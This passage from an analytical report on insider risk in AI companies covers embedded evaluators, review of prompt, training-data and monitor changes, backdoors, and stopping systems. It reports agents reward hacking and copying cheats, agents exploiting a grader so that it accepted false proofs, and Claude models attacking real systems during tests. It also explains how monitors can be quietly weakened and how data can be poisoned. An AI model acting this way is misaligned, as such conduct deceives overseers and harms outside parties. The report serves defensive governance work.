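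Reviewing the records after an incident also takes a lot of time and money. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and the AI that helped with the analysis cost about $400,000.

Rein cites a case whose timing OpenAI has published. An agent used the internet's address system, which turns website names into numbers, to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run wasn't stopped for another 2.5 hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the human review had started, so a monitor that flagged the behaviour instantly would have saved at most 15 minutes. This is only one case, and the behaviour was odd enough that a careful reviewer may have needed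 the time. A company that wants to respond faster should measure how long its reviewers take to decide, and how long they then wait for somebody with the right to act.

### Staff who spy on users

An observer can do harm without changing or copying anything. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring, which makes home security cameras. The agency alleged that a Ring employee spent months in 2017 watching thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women, and looked for cameras whose names suggested bedrooms or bathrooms. It also alleged that when a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million.

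People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so an AI company's logs are at least as tempting. Ring had given its employee access to every customer's recordings, so he needed no trick to view them. The supervisor's first answer is also worrying, because a manager can't easily tell snooping from hard work if the company never writes down how much viewing a job requires.

Masking removes some of the temptation. A program can replace names, addresses and account numbers with codes before an analyst sees the log. It should always use the same code for the same person, because an analyst looking for refund theft needs to see that ten refunds went to one account, but not whose it is. If he needs the name, he can ask a colleague who holds the list of codes. But masking works badly on free text, because a customer who describes her job, her town and her divorce may be recognisable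 without her name.

The company should also log the analysts' searches, with a reason for each. A program can then compare the searches with the support tickets and flags open at the time. An analyst who opens 300 conversations in a week when he had 40 flags to review should have to explain the other 260. Somebody outside his team should hold this second log, for the same reason the engineer shouldn't hold the first.

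Some business customers want their provider to keep no record of their conversations. A monitor can still check each request as it arrives and store only the result. But if a customer spreads an attack over twenty harmless-looking requests, no one can later connect them, and a reviewer who receives a flag can't read the text that caused it. Anthropic finished an internal report in March 2026 on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. In May it decided against setting a public deadline for changes, but said it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models.

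A provider could keep only the flagged conversations and encrypt them with a split key, so that no employee can browse them alone. If the provider keeps nothing, its customer, the shop, has the only record of what the shop's agent did. A rogue engineer who can edit the shop's log could then falsify it, and there would be no second copy to check it against.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

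All of these observers work for the company they watch, but embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and a workspace.

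The terms had improved quickly. In March, METR (2026) had read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and commented publicly on the company's redactions. Later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up the veto but can still require redactions.

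In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR and for Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

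| Observer | Access | Publication | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, including internal tools and non-public data | Its own reports, with no company veto | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
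| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Its own findings | Work stays within the selected run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | One report | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

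Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a training run or block a release. The evaluators have the right to observe, but each company decides how far that right extends. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects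 to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

The approval rule has a drawback that OpenAI's reply doesn't remove. An employee with a worry that management doesn't share is unlikely to be on a list that management wrote, and asking to speak to him identifies him to management. But letting any employee tell an outsider anything would make it easy to leak secrets. OpenAI could instead let an independent committee approve the conversations.

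The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, so somebody outside management will see them, but the public won't.

Redaction can limit observers almost as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could disclose that this evidence had been redacted and list much of what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

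Evaluators also add to the number of insiders. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded work can be safer than remote work, because evaluators can use the company's own devices and needn't receive secrets over the internet. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need and recording what they do. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban on taking paid work from banks they examined.

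### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on who may talk to an evaluator were already in dispute at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

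The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) takes the dismissals as evidence that AI companies can't be left to police themselves. Neither Koch, who helps whistleblowers in the industry, nor OpenAI is neutral. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers sent and which rule applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that was too vague or too strict for the work they had to do.

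Better rules, made in advance, could have made the dispute easier to settle. A company that invites evaluators in should write down what employees may tell them and through which channel. If it later wants to dismiss someone over such a conversation, the managers whose work the evaluators were examining shouldn't make the decision alone. Otherwise employees will assume it is safest to tell evaluators nothing, and the evaluators' right to interview them will be of little use.

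### Does a watcher need power?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

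The usual argument against letting evaluators intervene is that it would make them less independent. Suppose METR could veto Anthropic's training runs. If METR let one go ahead and later found that the model deceived its monitors, it would have to criticise its own decision in its report. Anthropic would also have a reason to show METR less, since any document might lead to an expensive delay. And people would have more reason to bribe or threaten an evaluator who could halt a run that costs millions of dollars a day.

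Internal auditors follow a similar principle. They check how well their company manages its risks, but they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. An auditor who also ran the monitoring would be auditing their own work. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), argues that AI companies should have internal auditors, partly to give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and partly to give whistleblowers someone to report to.

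This reply is more convincing against a veto than against an emergency brake. Using a brake once, on clear evidence, wouldn't turn an evaluator into a manager, though people would later ask why he hadn't used it on other occasions. The reply also doesn't address Gyges's point about revocable authority. An auditor can be independent without the power to stop a system, but not if the people he criticises can remove him.

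Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems, so they too observe without intervening. An American examiner can't stop a bank's trading himself either. But the bank can't ask him to leave, and, unlike METR, he has behind him an agency that can order the bank to end an unsafe practice.

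Even the authority to intervene doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that April. The supervisors had found many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They had the power to do so, but there was no point at which an unanswered warning automatically passed to someone else.

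Evaluators without authority have had some effect. OpenAI says it patched flaws that Rein and Kaufman found. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is decent evidence that METR will say unwelcome things. OpenAI's patches are weaker evidence that a company will act on them, because fixing a bug in a monitor costs far less than pausing a profitable model. No one has yet seen how a company responds when an embedded evaluator asks for something that expensive.

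It is also unclear when an evaluator should ask for a training run to be stopped. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" safety in the way those words suggest, and wants companies to publish evidence that others can judge. If experts have no agreed test for a dangerous training run, an evaluator with the power to stop one would mostly be enforcing their own opinion. Redactions also do more harm under this uncertainty, because other experts can't check a judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

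### A route to someone who can act, and a deadline

Observers can do without the power to stop a system if they are guaranteed a way to reach someone who has it, and if that person must answer by a fixed time. They should be able to reach that person without going through the managers whose work they are watching.

Transluce has most of such a route. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. But its published terms set no deadline for a reply. How well such a route works also depends on the people who hear the concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the non-profit isn't overseeing the company as closely as it should.

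Charnock and colleagues want each company to make one senior safety employee formally responsible for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if the company's own governance failed. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the company would publish its plan for acting on them. Waiting three months is reasonable for a weakness in how a company tests its models, but far too slow when an agent is already attacking another company.

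The deadline should therefore depend on how fast the harm grows. If the harm is already happening, the observer should be able to page everyone who can stop the system and expect an answer within minutes. If response times average ten minutes, as assumed earlier, a single duty officer would miss a ten-minute deadline 37% of the time, while four people paged together would all miss it 2% of the time. For a serious weakness that nobody is exploiting yet, the senior safety employee might have three days before the finding goes to the board.

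There must be a consequence when nobody answers an observer's alarm by the deadline. Usually, the matter should go to a more senior person, and the log should show who failed to answer. Stopping the system automatically would be too strong in most cases, because an observer could then halt any system by raising an alarm when nobody was likely to reply, which would give him a right to intervene.

Security researchers have long used publication to press companies to fix flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, can't order those companies to fix what it finds, but it gives them 90 days before it publishes the details. In January 2020 it reported that the companies had fixed 97.7% of the flaws in time. Most of them would presumably have fixed many of the flaws anyway, but some repairs had taken more than six months before the team began setting deadlines.

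An embedded evaluator can't make quite the same threat, because the company may redact the details. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is fair if the time is limited, but if the company could extend it indefinitely, the evaluator would have no threat left. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to publish that they raised a serious concern on a given date and that the company has not answered it, even if they can't say what the concern was.

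The evaluator's access should also last until he has tested the repair, because a promise to fix a flaw is the easiest way to meet a deadline. METR has not been able to confirm the repairs OpenAI says it has made, though OpenAI may well have made them all. The company can test the reporting route the same way it tests its approvers, by having someone report an invented finding without warning and timing how long the report takes to reach a person who could act on it.

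## Who may change prompts, training data and monitors

Anyone who can change a monitor's settings can decide what an observer sees, and the observer can only raise an alarm about what he sees. This makes misuse of the right to configure harder to notice than misuse of the other two rights. If someone stops the shop's refund agent, customers complain within minutes, and a thief who copies model weights has to get terabytes of data past whoever watches the network. After an edit to the configuration, however, the system keeps running and looks much as it did before.

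Suppose the shop's monitor gives every refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those above 70, about 40 a day. An engineer raises the threshold to 95, and the number falls to two. From the number of flags alone, the analysts can't distinguish this change from a real drop in fraud. An edit to the agent's prompt can do even more damage. The agent reads the same prompt before every conversation, so one added sentence can make it cheat all 10,000 customers from the moment the edit goes live.

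### From proposal to rollback

Suppose an engineer wants the agent to refund purchases under $50 without waiting for customers to return them. He only needs to add a sentence to the prompt, but a careful shop would put that change through five steps.

He first writes a proposal containing the exact sentence and the reason for it. This ties the change to a named person and gives the shop a record to check the live prompt against later. A colleague then reviews the proposal. She should read the whole revised prompt and test how the agent behaves with it, because a sentence that is harmless alone can do harm when combined with another. If an older line makes the agent treat each item in an order as a separate purchase, a customer who bought eight $45 shirts could now get $360 back and keep the shirts. Review can stop mistakes like this, as well as abuse by an engineer acting alone.

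Signing ties her approval to the text she read. A release program computes a fingerprint of the approved prompt and signs it with a key that neither she nor the engineer holds, and the agent's server refuses any prompt without a valid signature. This prevents the engineer from getting approval for one sentence and installing another. Signing doesn't make up for a careless review, since the program signs whatever she approves.

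The program then releases the new prompt to 1% of customers. If the sentence costs the shop $2 per customer per day, the shop loses $200 on the first day instead of $20,000. Gradual release is much better at catching mistakes than abuse, because a mistake usually affects many customers, while a rogue engineer's sentence might apply to a single bank account and leave the averages unchanged.

If something goes wrong, the last step is to roll back to the previous signed version. The duty officer should be able to do this alone, because two people have already approved the old text. But an old version may contain a security flaw that the shop has since fixed, so the program should refuse versions that the shop withdrew for security reasons. Rollback works badly for training data, because a model keeps what it learned from bad examples even after somebody deletes them. The company has to go back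 to a saved copy of the model and repeat the training.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, recommends similar steps for new models. Several people should authorise a release, and somebody independent should verify that the released model is the one they authorised. The log should record who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. Without a record of the intended behaviour, an investigator will find it hard to tell a mistake from sabotage.

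### Grok's three bad changes

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures with the instructions it gave Grok, its chatbot. The first came in February, when users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added a line to an xAI prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since the company let users read its prompts. He was partly right, because openness did expose the line, but only after one employee had been able to add it for every user without approval. By xAI's account,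 the employee meant well, so this was an insider's mistake rather than a malicious act.

The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, and Grok replied about the same topic. She told Newsday (2025) that somebody seemed to have hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, people noticed only because the edit was clumsy, and an instruction limited to questions about South African farms might have lasted for months.

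xAI took nearly two days to explain. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" and acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its code review. As Platformer noted, it did not say who. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review failed to restrain a junior engineer or somebody senior enough to ignore it, and the two failures need different repairs.

The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and, according to The Decoder, a 24-hour monitoring team.

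Within two months of these promises, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that supplied Grok with instructions, and the update restored old instructions the company had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI didn't blame an unauthorised edit this time. In the same week, users also complained that Grok's answers had moved to the political right. An outside expert quoted by Fortune (2025) attributed this to a change that xAI itself had made to the system prompt.

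The July failure is weak evidence about the promised review, because xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. If someone had, either the reviewer missed the old instructions or the review covered only the prompt file and not the code that added text to it. xAI did worse at publishing its prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison found that one line xAI blamed, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to the public page by hand, and Willison suggested having a program do it whenever a new prompt goes live. A week later, xAI did publish its next round of fixes (Willison, 2025).

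The monitoring team, if xAI had set it up by then, also did poorly. By the company's account, staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8, hours after the 11 p.m. update. No one turned the bot off until 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff noticed the problem.

A signature on the complete text that reaches the model would probably have prevented the July failure. The revived instructions would have made the text differ from the approved version, so the server would have refused it, whether the cause was malice or old code.

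### Backdoors now, secret loyalties later

Reviewers can read a bad prompt, but even careful ones may not be able to see that training data is harmful. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest hidden form of subversion is a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code.

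Backdoors are feasible today. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on that text, which let users bypass its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so applying the result to today's much bigger models requires some extrapolation.

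If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. An insider who can add documents after the filter has to plant only 250. Insiders also have an advantage with the data that companies use late in training to shape a model's behaviour, because most of it is private and an employee can read the filter's code before writing examples that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less thoroughly than text from the internet.

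A second approver may not help much against poisoned training data. In one experiment, called Phantom Transfer, researchers told an AI judge exactly how an attack worked and what behaviour it produced, and the judge still failed to remove the poisoned examples. Other researchers trained a backdoor into a model even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data. Against attacks like these, d, the share of bad requests that an approver catches, could be close to zero however carefully he reviews them. It makes more sense for him to check where each example came from and who has altered it since.

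A model with a secret loyalty would work for its attacker in many different situations without needing a trigger, adapting its plans and hiding what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the abilities this would require but may acquire them in the near future. Their report opens with an invented scenario in which Chinese spies subvert an American coding agent in 2028.

Executives are a particular concern because they often have the authority to override security controls and can influence the reviews meant to restrain them. A chief executive might try to make a powerful model loyal to himself. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the training data directly and attract less attention.

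Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset or a filter. They say the company should keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and log every transformation of it. It should test saved copies of the model throughout training, and examine their inner workings as well as their answers. After release, it should monitor the model on the assumption that an attack may have succeeded. Banerjee and Aarne admit that all these methods are immature and that many would slow the work down. They also suggest giving different stages of the filter to different teams, but warn that this could produce worse filters and leave only a few people who understand the whole filter.

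The easiest remedy is a canary test, in which somebody plants examples known to be malicious and checks whether the filter catches them. The filter's maintainer must not know which examples were planted, because a rogue maintainer could write a filter that catches only those.

Canaries would also have helped Anthropic judge one of its own checks on training data. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a process for examining a sample of the data used late in training for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing. That is a fair reason to save the effort, but an empty result could mean either that the data was clean or that the check couldn't detect the problem. The process looked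 for conflicts that Claude could detect, so an attack like Phantom Transfer might well have been missed.

### Which weights gave the answer

An attacker can also leave training alone and replace the finished weights with a version poisoned elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies fingerprint the approved weights, sign them, and regularly compare the model in use with the signed version. This is harder during training, because every update changes the weights, so there is no stable version to compare with.

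In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic first called the idea "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification", because a model's output can be secured in several ways. While building the prototype, Anthropic began to sign all the text that passes between its internal systems. The signatures have caught one very rare and harmless glitch, which suggests that they work but doesn't show that they would stop a skilled attacker.

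The simplest check of this kind would rerun a random sample of conversations on a trusted copy of the weights and compare the answers, allowing for small differences between machines. Suppose it reruns 1% of conversations. If an insider serves a poisoned model to a single customer who has 20 conversations a day, the check has an 18% chance of sampling at least one of that customer's conversations on the first day and a 94% chance within two weeks. It would usually miss a backdoor that the insider needs for only an hour.

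Inference verification also can't show that the approved weights are trustworthy. A model trained on poisoned data would pass, and so would a sound model with a malicious prompt. Anyone who can replace the reference copy can make any weights count as approved, so replacing it should require two people.

### Who may set the monitor

All of these checks have settings, and an insider who can change those settings does not need to defeat the checks. Therefore, nobody should control the thresholds, exemptions or logging of a monitor that covers them. This rule applies to engineers, their managers and the AI agents themselves.

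Exemptions deserve the most attention because they are hard to notice. Raising the shop's threshold cut the daily flags from 40 to two, which an alert analyst might question. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day and the engineer exempts one account that receives one of them, the monitor still covers 99.9% of refunds and the number of flags hardly changes. Switching off logging is worse in another way because it removes the evidence that could later reveal the theft.

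The person who maintains the monitor also needs oversight. Someone outside the maintainer's team, such as one of the security analysts, can receive a notice of every change the maintainer makes, but doesn't need the right to reverse it.

People who build monitors have a serious objection to separating these rights, because they need to make changes quickly. When attackers invent a new trick, builders need to add a rule against it immediately. They also need to fix faulty rules fast, since one may flag every refund and hide the real thefts among false alarms. Builders also learn by trial and error. The engineers who know best how an agent misbehaves are often those who built it, so a company that doesn't let them change the monitor may end up with a worse one.

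Most of this speed doesn't require the right to weaken a working monitor. Agent engineers can propose rules and explain what to look for without installing anything. A builder can run an experimental version beside the live one on the same refunds, with only the live version raising alarms, and try 20 ideas in a day without asking anyone. He can also tighten a rule immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Only a change that loosens the live monitor has to wait for approval. Suppose he makes 20 changes a week, of which 15 are experiments, three tighten a rule and two loosen one. If each approval takes half an hour, he waits one hour a week, compared with ten if every change needed approval.

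Some changes to a monitor are hard to classify as tightening or loosening, because a new version may catch more of one kind of fraud and less of another. The shop can run the new version on a collection of past thefts and count it as a loosening if it misses any that the old version caught. Tightening isn't always safe, since a rogue maintainer could hide one theft among thousands of false alarms. The shop should limit how many extra flags a maintainer can create alone.

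Requiring approval is difficult when a faulty rule forces the maintainer to loosen the monitor at two in the morning and nobody else is awake. The maintainer could move the rule's flags to a separate queue for four hours. The monitor would still record them, the change would expire automatically, and a colleague would review the queue in the morning. A rogue maintainer with an accomplice could still steal money during those hours but couldn't hide the loss.

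### A simulation connected to the internet

Separating these rights gives less protection against a misconfiguration that nobody has noticed. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic did not blame the misconfiguration alone, because the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real.

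A second reviewer might have caught the mistake if it entered through a proposed change, but only if the reviewer knew that the test had to be offline and could tell from the network settings that it wasn't. The fault lay in combining instructions that described a simulation with an ordinary network connection, so someone who read only the instructions or only the network settings would have missed it. If the connection had been there from the start, perhaps as a default, there would have been no change to review.

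A check on the running system would be more reliable. Before each test, a program inside the test environment could try to reach several outside addresses and block the test if it reached any. This takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It could miss an unusual route to the internet, so the company would still want an alarm on the outside connection. Someone other than the testers should control both the check and the alarm, since a team in a hurry will be tempted to skip a check that keeps blocking its work.

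### Amazon and the approvals that nobody needed

An agent working with an engineer's permissions can make mistakes like these wherever the engineer has access. Early in 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's account of the report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them, with the same permissions. According to The Decoder, they also said that the engineers in this incident and one other had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

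Amazon rejected the story and blamed user error. It said a misconfigured role had given the engineer too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The event affected one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". A posted copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if a second incident did happen, but in a system that customers don't use.

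Amazon may well be right that the agent was incidental, but its explanation still supports dividing the rights. An engineer had more access than the job needed, and no one else had to agree before the agent deleted something important. The company has since required peer review for access to production, the systems that customers rely on. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. A peer who approves an hour of access also hasn't approved a deletion made during that hour, just as approving access to the weights is a weaker check than approving a single transfer. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but if the engineer who gave it the task also authorises the action, only one person has made the decision.

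In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the deletion may have just fixed an error. A company should still keep both versions of such a document and record who changed it and why, because staff who promote a tool have a reason to play down its part in an outage.

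Fortune (2026) repeated a report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. A second engineer would have prevented the wiki mistake only if they had known the page was out of date. If they had asked the same tool, they would probably have got the same bad advice and approved the change with more confidence.

### An AI as the second reviewer

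A company whose agents propose hundreds of changes a day can't have a person read each one carefully, so it will be tempted to let an AI system give the second approval. But reviewers with similar training may share blind spots. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some evidence on this from 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the faulty test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents could see a teammate's cheat with a note that it had been accepted, 94% cheated.

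In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission from AI workers. It used the same model as the workers but approved only one of 172 cheating submissions, so the shared training didn't stop it from catching them. Yet of the 172 workers who then saw a cheating submission, nearly always with a note that it had been rejected, 59 cheated too. The record of rejected work showed other agents how to cheat. A company could let investigators but not agents read rejected proposals. Vaid suggests testing whether that stops cheating from spreading.

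The reviewer's rare mistakes may also do more harm than they seem to. If agents submit 50 cheats a day and the reviewer accepts one in 172, it will accept one about every three and a half days, and most agents that see it may copy it. In another of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record added that an audit had later overturned the decision. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before an acceptance than after it. Despite a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. For agents, then, review before release is considerably more useful than review afterwards.

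An automated check can also fail in the same way every time. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 in the first hour when one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the program had accepted false proofs for the other 34. A tired human reviewer might have accepted a few false proofs, but probably not all 34.

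The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks, and Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of these experiments involved changes to prompts, datasets or monitors. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheats were also fairly easy to recognise, since the code had to single out particular test inputs or alter the test. A rogue engineer would disguise his change, and might add text to the proposal that steers the AI reviewer towards approval. Vaid also did not compare the AI reviewer with a human one. The miss rate of one in 172 is encouraging for routine code, but it is not a reliable estimate for sabotage.

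An AI reviewer also has a prompt, a threshold and a list of exemptions. If the engineer who proposes a change can edit any of them, he controls both approvals. An AI system could reasonably give the second approval for a change that the shop can undo in a minute, such as a new greeting in the refund agent's prompt. A person should approve changes to training data, monitors and the AI reviewer, and should see the AI's comments only after forming an opinion.

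## Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

A change to a prompt or a monitor can usually wait half an hour for a colleague's approval, but an agent that is already doing harm can't be left running that long. A company therefore has to know how much of its response time an extra approval would take.

### Four steps from alarm to stop

To stop a system, someone has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether it is serious enough to justify a stop, get authority if they don't already have it, and carry out the stop. Requiring a second approver directly increases only the time it takes to get authority.

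Suppose the shop's refund agent starts paying invented claims. The monitor takes 15 minutes to flag the payments, an analyst takes 20 to decide that they are fraudulent, one of the four people on call answers after 2.5, and stopping the agent takes one, for a total of 38.5 minutes. If two of the four must approve the stop, the average wait for approval rises to 5.8 minutes, as calculated earlier, and the total grows by less than 10%. A better monitor would shorten this shop's response far more than dropping the second approval would. If the monitor took five seconds and the analyst two minutes, the response would take 5.6 minutes with one approval and 8.9 with two, or about 60% longer.

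The steps also affect one another. An analyst who needs a colleague's agreement may spend longer gathering evidence before asking. Carrying out the stop can also take longer than people expect. Many online services give a program a temporary pass that stays valid for an hour, so an agent may keep working after someone cancels the password behind it. A company can find such delays by timing all four steps in a drill.

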